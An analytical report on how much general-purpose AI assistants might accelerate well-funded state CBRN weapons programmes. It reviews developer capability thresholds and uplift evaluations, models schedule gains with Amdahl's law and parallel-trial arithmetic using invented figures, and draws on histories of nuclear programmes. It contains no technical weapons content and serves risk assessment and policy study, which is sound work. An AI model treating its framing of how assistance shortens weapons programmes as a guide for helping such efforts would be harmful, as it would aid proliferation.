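# How much general-purpose AI tools speed up well-funded state weapons programmes

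## What uplift means when the actor is a state

A general-purpose AI tool is a model or assistant built for ordinary work such as writing, coding, analysis and research. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. Weapons programmes also involve a great deal of ordinary work. Their staff read papers, debug software, plan purchases and write reports, and these tools could help them do it. AI companies, governments and arms-control specialists have therefore tried to work out how much such tools would help someone who wants a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Most of this research is about amateurs or small groups.

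A state weapons programme is a government-backed effort to develop a weapon, with its own staff, budget and facilities. It already employs people who know the field, and it had search engines and spreadsheets long before language models. For a state, uplift therefore means how much the AI tool adds to the expertise and tools the programme already has.

Uplift is the usual name for the difference between what an actor achieves with an AI tool and what the same actor would achieve without it. The baseline is what the actor would have used and achieved without the tool. Much of the literature behind both terms concerns amateurs. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability that comes from the model, beyond what public tools provide. (CBRN stands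 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A definition for states cannot assume that the actor is a non-expert or has only public tools.

The line between general-purpose and specialist AI tools is unclear, because a product with a specialist name can be a general-purpose tool with different permissions. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it runs on the same parameters as the company's main model, with no additional training data. It differs in which questions it answers and who may use it.

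### Five things a tool might change

A tool could shorten the time to a first working result, raise the chance of getting one at all, cut the cost, improve the quality of the weapon, or make the effort easier to hide. "Acceleration" refers only to the first of these effects. Its natural measure is the speed-up factor, which is the time needed without the tool divided by the time needed with it. A tool that shortens a programme from ten years to eight gives a speed-up factor of 1.25.

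People often conflate these five meanings. "AI helps a state build a weapon" could mean that the state gets the weapon two years sooner, or on the same date at half the cost, and a foreign ministry would respond quite differently to each.

The five affect one another, though. Suppose each attempt at a difficult step takes a time *t* and works with probability *p*, and the team tries again after each failure. The expected time to the first success is *t*/*p*. If an assistant catches enough mistakes to raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected time falls from 2*t* to about 1.67*t*, a speed-up of 1.2, even though each attempt still takes *t*.

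Money saved can shorten a programme if it funds parallel work, but it may simply return to the treasury. Concealment may help a programme escape sanctions and sabotage, but it can also mean giving up the easy suppliers. Better tools might even delay completion if the leadership responds by asking for a better weapon. If a programme would never have succeeded without the tools, it has no speed-up factor because there is no earlier finishing date to compare against. The chance of success is then the only sensible measure.

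Studies of uplift can omit time entirely. Gupta and colleagues had technical specialists grade attack plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, while a separate panel estimated the odds that security forces would stop the plotters. This sensibly separates technical success from concealment, but their metrics don't include time, and nobody can convert a better grade into months saved.

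### Why the baseline decides the answer

The speed-up from an AI tool depends on what the tool is compared with. Suppose a student working alone with an AI assistant produces a sound set of drawings for a footbridge in ten weeks. (All the figures in this example are invented.) She would have needed fifty weeks with only textbooks, which makes the speed-up 5, twenty-five weeks with a search engine and a spreadsheet, which makes it 2.5, or eleven weeks with a rival company's assistant, which makes it 1.1. If she could have hired a consultant who also needed ten weeks, the speed-up is 1, and the tool saved her the consultant's fee but no time.

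An engineering firm with the same commission and the same assistant already has structural engineers, licensed software and old bridge designs. Without the assistant, the firm would need twelve weeks, including seven for a ground survey and planning approval that no software can speed up. The assistant cuts the other five weeks to three, so the job takes ten weeks instead of twelve, a speedup of 1.2 times.

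A state weapons programme resembles the firm, so it would be a mistake to apply the student's figure of 5 or 2.5 to it, however carefully that figure was measured.

Unlike the student, the firm can choose whether to use the assistant alongside its engineers or in place of them. If it replaced the engineers with recent graduates using the assistant, the work might take fifteen weeks. That is a speed-up factor of 0.8, meaning a slowdown, but the firm would save a lot on salaries. An AI tool could be good at substituting for experts but bad at speeding them up, or the reverse.

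Starting a plan is also different from improving one, and Gupta and colleagues measure the two separately. In one comparison, some people plan with the model from the outset while others use an ordinary search engine. In the other, a single group writes a plan without the model on the first day and revises it with the model on the second. Revision is closer to the situation of a state programme that already has years of work behind it. The volunteers are still a poor match for such a programme's technical staff, most of whom would have been ineligible, because the study deliberately excluded anyone with a degree in the field from its chemical and biological scenarios.

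AI developers complicate the measurement of uplift by fixing the baseline at a past date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. Anthropic's equivalent policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), uses the world of 2023. Anthropic says it chose this baseline to understand how much risk the current generations of models create, and it concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

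Measuring uplift against a frozen baseline captures everything AI has added since the chosen date, while measuring it against the next-best available model captures only what one more release adds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a related distinction between "marginal" risk, meaning what the company's models add beyond other developers' models, and "absolute" risk, meaning the level if every developer had similar models and practices. The two baselines could give very different results for a state, because a programme that loses access to one company's assistant can try another's or run an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with enough hardware can use privately. A single release might therefore add almost nothing for that programme even if AI as a whole had saved it a year.

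### How Anthropic separates novices from funded teams

The most careful public attempts to separate amateurs from funded teams are in the developers' own capability thresholds. A threshold is the "if" in an if-then commitment. As Anthropic explains it, if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, then the company should bring in stricter safeguards. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy by GovAI. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the company has listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

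Anthropic's 2025 policy had two weapons thresholds. One of them, CBRN-3, applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic assumed these attackers would have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start, and it aimed the matching safeguards at non-state adversaries.

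On 31 March 2025, Anthropic added CBRN-4, its threshold for state programmes, to its policy, where it remained for about a year. The threshold covered models able to "substantially uplift" the development capabilities of "moderately resourced state programs" that had their own expert teams. Its examples were novel weapons design, a dramatic reduction in technical barriers, and "substantially accelerating existing processes".

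Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 was the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Because the definition measures progress only up to that level, a model could save years for a state that already had such a team and still not meet it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, replaces both. Its two weapons thresholds, called CB-1 and CB-2 in Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), cover only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns non-novel weapons and the same actors as CBRN-3, individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds. To meet it, a model must be able to "significantly help" them make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

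CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing them. In practice, a well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model to carry the work from design through to deployment, where otherwise it would have needed to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The footnotes do much of the defining:

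- The small number of specialists is, for example, hundreds.
- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The harm in view is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

The CB-2 threshold no longer mentions states or acceleration. Anthropic's February risk report already referred to "moderately resourced threat actors", with expert-backed teams as an example, and the company revised the threshold again in May to track its threat model better. The wording does not exclude governments, but the team in the footnote is small by the standards of a national programme, and the test is whether a model can substitute for one of those few hundred specialists. If a state already employs one, a model could cross CB-2 and change little for it. If the state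 cannot recruit one, the model might make a stalled project workable, which would primarily raise the chance of success rather than save time. In both cases, the threshold does not measure how many months the state would save.

Anthropic now addresses speed in a separate threshold, for automated research and development. This covers AI that could fully automate, or "dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. At this threshold, the company recommends protection against misuse by any team of users, "including those backed by top-tier states".

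For now, Anthropic tests only the AI part of the threshold, partly because it finds AI research easier to assess than other fields. One way to meet the threshold is to double the rate of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. The company warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its pace. Similarly, if staff at a weapons laboratory report that they write code twice as fast, the laboratory is not necessarily developing weapons twice as fast.

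Anthropic also clarified in July that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI progress held steady only because AI tools were offsetting some other slowdown, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without them. This test is a poor guide for a weapons programme, though it may suit Anthropic's purpose of catching runaway acceleration in AI research. If export controls tightened every year and AI assistance just kept a weapons programme on schedule, an observer would see no acceleration, even though the uplift could be large.

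### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's biological and chemical thresholds divide along similar lines. A model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help than 2021 tools in creating known threats, and OpenAI associates this level with terrorism by non-state actors. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the technical work without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. The Critical level implicitly covers state scientists because they are experts, though OpenAI does not single them out. According to Infobae, OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High, one level below Critical.

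OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that it could not have been achieved with the tools of 2021 at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. If AI only helps a state build a weapon sooner, and the state could already have built it for the same money, the outcome arguably fails this test.

OpenAI comes closest to addressing state programmes in its treatment of nuclear weapons, a "research category" that it studies without having set High and Critical levels. Its concerns there include a model that could "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". Read literally, that wording requires both speed and concealment, so it leaves out programmes that are already widely known, including some that worry governments most.

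This wording was still in use in late October 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Yet the model release covered in Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) on 27 October still relied on the April 2025 version. A new version could change this account.

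Google DeepMind is harder to classify. Gupta and colleagues cite its *Frontier Safety Framework* alongside those of Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, and conclude that the four largely call for tests on non-experts. That suggests a focus on novices, but it is weak evidence about how DeepMind treats states, because the same summary covers Anthropic, whose CB-2 plainly concerns a funded team with PhDs.

Even where a threshold covers states, developers have not put a figure on how much help is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies and found that thresholds often rest on subjective words with no measurable condition. One such phrase, "substantially accelerating" in the old CBRN-4, could have meant three months or five years. Anthropic and OpenAI do specify speed-up factors for AI research. Anthropic's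 is two, and OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a factor of five over the pace of 2024, sustained for several months.

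## How time saved on tasks becomes time saved on a programme

An engineer who finishes a report in a quarter of the usual time speeds up her programme only if somebody was waiting for the report. In project planning, the critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest date a project can finish. *Best Practice 6*, in the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guidance, describes it as the longest continuous sequence of activities in a schedule.

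Suppose a ministry needs a building and a set of equipment drawings before it can install anything, and two teams work on them at the same time. In this invented example, the building takes 36 months and the drawings take 24. An AI assistant that halves the drawing time doesn't bring installation forward, because the ministry still has to wait for the building. If the drawings took 40 months without the assistant, halving that time would save the drawing team 20 months but bring installation forward by only four, from month 40 to month 36, when the building is finished.

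With the slower drawings, the assistant moves the critical path from the drawing office to the building site. According to GAO's *Critical Path Management*, managers have to recalculate the critical path after every update, because tasks that finish early or late change which others are critical. Anyone forecasting an AI tool's effect has to do the same. The more the tool shortens some tasks, the more likely it is that a task it cannot shorten will determine the completion date.

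When task lengths are uncertain, speeding up one task can shorten the schedule somewhat even if it wasn't clearly the critical task beforehand. Suppose two tasks run side by side, and each is equally likely to take 10 months or 20. Each takes 15 months on average, but finishing both takes 17.5, because there is a three in four chance that at least one takes 20. If a tool made the first task take 10 months every time, finishing both would take 15 months on average. The tool would save an average of five months on the task and 2.5 months on the schedule.

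Operations researchers already model state weapons programmes as schedules of tasks. In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, by Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), one side tries to speed up the schedule and the other tries to delay it. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, by Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), uses a similar model with uncertain task times. In such a model, an AI tool would shorten some of the tasks, and the opposing side could respond by delaying whichever tasks then mattered most.

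### Amdahl's law

The standard formula for this problem is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued against relying on ever more processors, because part of a program's work has to run in sequence no matter how many processors there are. When the law is applied to a project, *p* is the share of critical-path time that a tool can speed up, and *s* is the factor by which the tool speeds up that share.

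Call the original duration 1. The part the tool does not touch still takes 1 − *p*, and the part it helps with now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

speed-up factor = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the factor approaches its ceiling of 1 / (1 − *p*). A tool that can help with half of the critical path cannot speed up the programme by more than a factor of 2, however much it speeds up that half.

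Suppose a weapons programme lasts 120 months. Desk work (reading, calculating, coding, planning and writing) takes up 30 months of the critical path, so *p* is 0.25. Building, testing and waiting take up the other 90. If an assistant makes the desk work four times faster, it takes 7.5 months instead of 30. The whole programme then takes 97.5 months, or just over eight years, which is a speed-up factor of 1.23. The ceiling is 1.33, which the programme would reach only if desk work took no time.

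A better AI model may raise either of the two quantities in the formula, so they are easy to confuse. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, distinguishes between them, using "capability" for the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all and "efficiency" for how much it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. It also treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

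In the invented programme, the share of the critical path that the tool speeds up matters much more than the size of the speed-up, *s*. Raising *s* from 4 to 100 cuts the programme's duration from 97.5 months to 90.3. Keeping *s* at 4 but widening the tool's reach from 25 to 35 percent of the critical path cuts it to 88.5. An assistant that could also help with some of the physical work would therefore shorten the programme more than one that did the same paperwork twenty-five times faster.

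Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, apply a variant of the formula to civilian laboratories. They divide the compressible time by an acceleration factor, then add the incompressible time, such as the time cells need to grow. Their example is a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, 3 of which are incompressible. Doubling the speed of the cognitive work alone shortens the project to 24 months, a factor of 1.5. Making the cognitive work alone 100 times faster shortens it to 12.2 months, a factor of about 3. To reach a factor of 10, they have to assume that robots also make the compressible physical work 25 times faster, in which case the 3 incompressible months make up about 83 percent of the project.

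Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led and found that cognitive tasks took 73 percent of the time, much more than the 25 percent desk share. Applying that figure to a weapons programme would be rash, because the sample is small, the figure is a share of total project time rather than of the critical path, and the cognitive tasks include publishing papers, which was one of the slowest stages and which a secret programme can skip. A programme that has to build its own facilities would also have more physical work. Still, 25 percent could easily be too low, particularly for a programme whose facilities already exist.

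Desk tasks can also take far more calendar time than working time. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. A tool that halved those six hours would barely shorten the 17 weeks. Similarly, a purchase request may sit in a ministry's in-tray for two months, and an assessor who counted that wait as compressible desk work would badly overstate *p*.

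### The same programme with more money

The calculation so far compares the programme with AI to the same programme without it, assuming nothing else changes. But a well-funded state could have spent money to speed up the desk work without AI. Suppose extra staff alone would halve it, from 30 months to 15. The baseline is then 105 months, and how much more time the AI tool saves depends on how its effect combines with that of the extra staff.

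If the tool does the work the new staff would have done, adding them saves no more time, and the desk work takes 7.5 months and the programme 97.5 with or without them. The state saves 7.5 months, a speedup of 1.08 times. If the tool instead makes every member of the larger team four times faster, the gains multiply, so the desk work becomes eight times faster and the programme takes 93.75 months. That saves 11.25 months, a speedup of 1.12 times.

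If desk work makes up 60 percent of the programme, it accounts for 72 months and all other work for 48, and every effect is larger.

| Invented 120-month programme | Desk share 25 percent | Desk share 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, desk work 4 times faster | 97.5 months (factor 1.23, ceiling 1.33) | 66 months (factor 1.82, ceiling 2.5) |
| Extra staff alone, desk work 2 times faster | 105 months | 84 months |
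| AI replaces the staff gain | 97.5 months, saving 7.5 (factor 1.08) | 66 months, saving 18 (factor 1.27) |
| AI and staff gains multiply | 93.75 months, saving 11.25 (factor 1.12) | 57 months, saving 27 (factor 1.47) |

The factors in the last two rows compare AI with a programme that has already hired staff. The share of work done at desks matters more here than whether AI replaces staff or multiplies their output, and both matter more than most of the disputed differences in model capability.

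Multiplying is probably the less realistic of the two assumptions, because a larger team with faster tools produces more work that senior staff have to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a simple model of this. It divides a task into many small decisions and adds up the human effort that remains when an AI agent carries them out: specifying what is wanted, breaking the task into pieces, checking the results and correcting errors. Each kind of effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, so a better agent reduces the human effort per decision but doesn't eliminate it.

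In one of Liang's simulations, 30 percent of the decisions are novel, meaning that the agent cannot guess what its user wants, and specifying each of them takes one unit of human effort. Human effort averages 0.84 units per decision with a middling agent and 0.36 with a much better one that also catches most of its own mistakes. Of that 0.36, 0.30 goes on specifying the novel decisions, so further improvement would save very little effort unless it also made fewer decisions novel. Liang acknowledges that the settings are made up and that the linear growth in human effort follows almost directly from the assumptions. He also notes that one likely way for the model to fail is that the agent learns during the task and so needs less and less instruction.

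AI saves a rich programme the full 22.5 months if the state cannot find enough qualified people it trusts. Such a state cannot reach the 105-month baseline by hiring, so the right comparison is still 120 months.

### Fewer failed trials

This calculation treats the 90 months away from the desk as fixed, which is its most doubtful assumption. Physical work in research includes a lot of repetition. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) introduces the problem of uncertain research with the example of Thomas Edison, who reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. An AI tool that operates no equipment could still shorten the physical work if its advice led to fewer failures.

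A 12-month trial that succeeds half the time takes 24 months on average if it is repeated until it succeeds. If better advice from an AI tool raises the success rate to three in four, the average falls to 16 months. The tool would save eight months of laboratory time by halving the chance that each trial fails.

Suppose that two such trials, run consecutively, account for 48 of the 90 months in the invented programme. Better advice saves 16 months, more than twice the 7.5 that faster desk work saved in the well-staffed version. Together they cut that version from 105 months to 81.5, a speedup of 1.29 times. Faster desk work alone could have given a speedup of at most 105/90, or 1.17 times. Amdahl's law still holds, but *p* should have included the trials, and anyone who measured only how fast people write and code would have missed most of the gain.

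Liang points to Gustafson's law, a well-known reply to Amdahl, as another route to the same result. Faster tools let people take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the old work sooner. A design team that used to compare three options before committing to a trial could compare thirty. Its desk work would take as long as before, and the benefit would appear a year later as a trial that worked.

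Small improvements in reliability also compound. If a result depends on ten steps and each goes right 90 percent of the time, all ten go right only 35 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, all ten go right 60 percent of the time.

How much time this saves depends on when the team finds its mistakes. If an error stays hidden until a final test and the team then has to start again, it needs 2.9 full runs on average when each step succeeds 90 percent of the time and 1.7 when each succeeds 95 percent of the time, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. If the team notices each error at once and repeats only that step, the speed-up is less than 1.06 times. Money and experience improve inspection, so a mature programme will tend to be nearer the lower figure. The argument from compounding applies best to programmes that cannot detect errors partway through.

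The benefit of advice also depends on why the trials fail. Advice can prevent failures caused by a wrong calculation or an overlooked publication, but it helps much less with a contaminated batch, a late delivery or a technician's lack of practice. An expert team has presumably already eliminated many of the mistakes that reading could prevent. A rise in the success rate from 50% to 75% is therefore a strong assumption for such a team, though not an absurd one when the work is new to everybody.

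By the same arithmetic, the tool can also slow a programme down. Liang calculates that an agent which gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a hundred steps without error only 36.6 percent of the time, so people have to keep stopping to check it. If a programme trusted confident but wrong advice and its trials succeeded 40 percent of the time instead of 50, repeating the 12-month trial until it succeeded would take 30 months on average instead of 24.

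### What money can buy

A rich programme has other ways to deal with failure. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), Scherer, an economist who studied American weapons procurement with M. J. Peck in the early 1960s, lists ways a project can spend money to save time. It can assign more talent to the work, though each addition helps less than the one before. It can overlap steps, starting one before the previous one has produced all its information. It can also pursue several approaches at once so that at least one works early.

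Trying several approaches in parallel shortens a programme much as better advice does. In the 1966 paper, Scherer gives the chance that at least one of *N* independent approaches succeeds as 1 − *q*^*N*, where *q* is the chance that any one of them fails. Two trials that each have a 50 percent chance of success give 1 − 0.25, or 75 percent. If a programme runs two trials at a time, the expected time to a success is therefore 16 months, the same as if AI had raised a single trial's chance of success to 75 percent.

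The parallel programme pays for 2.7 trials on average, compared with 1.3 for the programme with better advice. For a state that can easily afford the extra trials, the tool would mainly save money.

Such a state could do both. With two trials at a time, each with a 75 percent chance of success, the expected time to a success is 12.8 months. The tool then saves 3.2 months per success, compared with 8 for a programme that can afford only one trial at a time. Running both of the invented programme's trials this way, with the extra staff, lowers the baseline from 105 months to 89 and the duration with AI to about 75, so the speed-up is 1.19 instead of 1.29.

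The formula assumes that trials fail independently, which may not be true inside one organisation. Scherer warned in 1966 that parallel teams under the same leadership tend to follow the narrow line their leaders favour. Teams that share a mistake will fail together, however much is spent on running them in parallel. Outside advice could then be more useful than the formula implies, provided it does not share the mistake. But if all the teams rely on the same source, it could also lead them into a shared mistake. Hebenstreit and colleagues raise the possibility that dominant AI models will make research approaches more alike.

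Each further cut in a programme's schedule also tends to cost more than the last. Scherer gives the example of a problem with ten possible approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of success. Trying all ten at once gives an 89 percent chance of success within one period, at the cost of ten trials. Trying them one after another gives the same overall chance over ten periods, but the team can stop at the first success, so it pays for only about four and a half trials on average. For 99 percent confidence of success, compressing the work from twenty-five periods into one multiplies the expected cost by about 4.3. Running all the trials at once also prevents the team from using the results of one to improve another, and a larger budget cannot make up for that.

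An early calculation by the economist Richard Nelson, retold by Scherer in 2011, shows that each additional parallel prototype saves less time. An aircraft developer spends 20 months building a prototype to find out whether a design is good or poor. The design has a 40 percent chance of being good. A good design needs another 20 months and a poor one another 50, so the expected total with one prototype is 58 months. With two in parallel, it falls to 50.8 months, and the expected cost falls slightly, from $90 million to $88 million. On the same assumptions, a third prototype saves a further 4.3 months and a fourth 2.6, but the expected cost rises. More prototypes can't bring the total below 40 months, because even a good design takes that long.

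A state will pay more for a result it wants more. In Scherer's models, the larger the benefits that follow success, the more approaches are worth running at once. A government in a great hurry has therefore probably already paid to cut much of the avoidable delay, which would leave less time for AI to save. A government in no hurry might use AI to spend less instead of finishing sooner.

Measurements from industry broadly support a trade-off between time and cost. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) estimated this trade-off for twenty-nine product innovations and studied what determines its elasticity (the percentage change in cost for each one percent change in time). *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of twenty manufacturing plants built abroad with US technology, found that shortening a project raised its cost proportionally more if the project was large or used technology that nobody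 had yet commercialised. A first weapons programme would usually have both features.

Some people dispute that speed costs money. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer and his colleagues that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Some evidence supports him. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) examined 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and estimated that about 88 percent could have been both faster and cheaper. An average project would have saved $6.3 million by finishing a month sooner.

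Oil and gas projects involve less scientific uncertainty than weapons research, so this does not overturn Scherer's argument. It does suggest that many real projects waste time that better management could recover, and a planning assistant might recover some of it. But Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that efficiency was associated with experienced managers, larger firms and political stability, none of which a chatbot supplies. A better schedule would not be enough by itself either. In one of Scherer's calculations from 1966, the best arrangement of sixty trials over six periods cost only 3.3 percent less than running ten in each period.

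Hiring can speed up a programme only so much. In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. New staff need training, which takes existing staff away from their work, and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed. Brooks called the law an oversimplification, and it is relevant mainly to hiring for a programme that is already behind, rather than hiring at the start.

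AI assistants avoid some of this trouble because, as Hebenstreit and colleagues note, an organisation can deploy them at once, without the lengthy onboarding a human team needs. They may therefore be most useful late in a project, when extra people would slow it down. Someone still has to explain the project's history to the assistant and check its output, and in a late project that person is already overworked.

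### What an assessor would have to estimate

Estimating a speed-up factor for a real programme requires at least seven quantities. The examples below again use the invented programme with 30 months of desk work.

- The desk share of the critical path. Only time that people spend working on tasks the tool can help with should count, so waiting for a signature stays out. The assessor also has to ask which tasks would become critical once these were shorter.
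- The speed-up on those tasks. Hebenstreit and colleagues put current tools at about 2 for research work generally. What matters is the figure for people as skilled as the programme's own staff, doing work as unfamiliar as theirs.
- The staff the programme has, and those it could hire. This decides whether the baseline is nearer 120 months or 105, and whether the tool's gain replaces the gain from hiring or multiplies it.
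- The cost of checking. If the tool reduces the desk work to 7.5 months but experts spend another 7.5 months checking its output, the total is 15. Extra staff could have achieved that alone, so in the case where AI replaces their gain it would save no time at all.
- The failure rate of trials. The assessor needs to know how often they fail and how many the programme already runs in parallel, but also why they fail, because only some causes respond to advice.
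- The limits that secrecy puts on using the tool. If security rules keep it away from half of the desk work, the saving without extra staff drops from 22.5 months to 11.25. Running an open-weight model on the programme's own machines could ease the restriction, possibly with a weaker model.
- How much of the programme remains when the tool arrives. A tool that appears at month 60, when only 10 months of desk work are left, saves 7.5 months. That is a factor of 1.14 on the remaining five years and 1.07 on the whole programme.

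## What delayed past state programmes

The hypothetical 120-month programme leaves out problems that real programmes have had, such as purges and a dictator's son-in-law in charge. The best-known histories attribute more of the delay to poor management than to a lack of technical information. If they are right, desk work takes up a smaller share of a badly run programme's time than a list of its technical tasks would suggest.

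### Why nuclear programmes became slower

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Jacques Hymans, 2012) lists 17 states that made a dedicated effort to get nuclear weapons. Hymans measures the time from the decision to pursue the bomb to the first successful test, or to usable weapons in the rare cases without a test. The seven projects that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Six others ended without a bomb, and Iran's was unresolved when Hymans wrote.

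Later weapons programmes tended to take longer even though more technical information was available to them, which suggests that information was not the main constraint. The United States took three years from 1942, when the whole field was new, while North Korea took 29 years from 1980, despite having decades of earlier physics research to draw on. Most of the later states had also run a research reactor for years before they tried to build a weapon.

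The 17-year average depends heavily on North Korea. It covers only three countries, and without North Korea it falls to 11.5 years, the average of South Africa (5) and Pakistan (18). The drop in the success rate is harder to dismiss. Hymans admits his data are "hardly unimpeachable", but he says other lists of nuclear projects show the same trends.

Hymans blames management for the delays. A nuclear project needs large numbers of technical workers to be meticulous for years. He argues that they will be if they have ample resources, control over their own working methods and some emotional commitment to the goal, usually national pride. A leader who meddles in their work or politicises it undermines these conditions. Strong state institutions restrain such leaders, but not a ruler who treats the state as his own property. Most of the states that sought nuclear weapons after 1970 were closer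 to having this kind of ruler.

His two main cases are China and Iraq. In China, General Nie Rongzhen shielded the scientists from political interference, and they tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after the decision to build one. A Carnegie Endowment review (2013) gives about half a decade, presumably counting from a later start. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear effort in 1987 and tightened political control over it. The project stopped after the 1991 Gulf War.

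*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of Hymans's book and his reply. One reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, pointed out that Saddam largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani put more weight on Iraq's weak industry, its shortage of technical staff, and the scientist in charge, who discouraged contact between groups and insisted on an unproven method. He also thought that Mao's China interfered with its scientists more than Saddam did with his, yet China succeeded. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, added that the Soviet Union had the second-fastest project in history despite being the type of state Hymans expected to be slow.

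Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people such as Nie can overcome. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can credit any success that doesn't fit to a gifted manager. The Iraqi record seems to support a broader claim about bad management better than the specific claim about political meddling. It is also consistent with a shortage of skilled people. That matters here because an AI tool might ease such a shortage but could do little about how Hussein Kamel ran the programme.

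### Iraq and Libya

*Unclear physics* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) compares Iraq's failure to build nuclear weapons with Libya's. Asmussen, in *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a Norwegian review of the book, writes that both programmes were well financed and received international assistance. According to The New York Review of Books, Iraq had scientists as well as money, while Libya began with almost nothing and used its oil revenue to buy what it needed.

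Braut-Hegghammer attributes the delays to a lack of state capacity, roughly a government's ability to get things done through its own institutions. Fear made the problem worse by hiding delays from leaders, who then had no reason to fix them. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) summarise her argument that the two dictators' demands led frightened scientists and officials to give unrealistic accounts of their timetables and progress.

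Historians disagree about how close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon. According to the Wilson Center's announcement of a seminar on the book *Unclear Physics*, Iraq almost succeeded and Libya did not come close. Kampani reads Hymans as showing that Saddam was never close before 1991. The New York Review's critic adds that the leaders of both countries were ambivalent about the weapons and put the regime's ideology first, so some of the lost time may reflect a lack of urgency rather than incompetence.

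Kampani sees a more general problem behind these failures. Political leaders lack the expertise to judge what their scientists tell them, and secrecy removes the outside reviewers who would normally help. An AI assistant might partly make up for this, since a leader or an honest official could ask it whether a timetable was realistic or a reported result made sense. But a leader with an assistant could also overrule his scientists more often and with more confidence, which would slow the work down if Hymans is right.

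### The argument that the bomb is easy

Many specialists have thought a determined state could build nuclear weapons without much trouble. The nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp has argued that much of the technology is within reach of states with modest means. Hymans quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even fairly unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to build them. He also quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear establishment, who thought any well-industrialised and determined society could do it in under three years.

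One of their examples was Brazil, whose project Hymans's data list as abandoned after 12 years. Fuhrmann suggests that Brazil's need for a bomb faded as its security improved. If so, the abandonment does not show that the work was too hard, and Brazil is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems.

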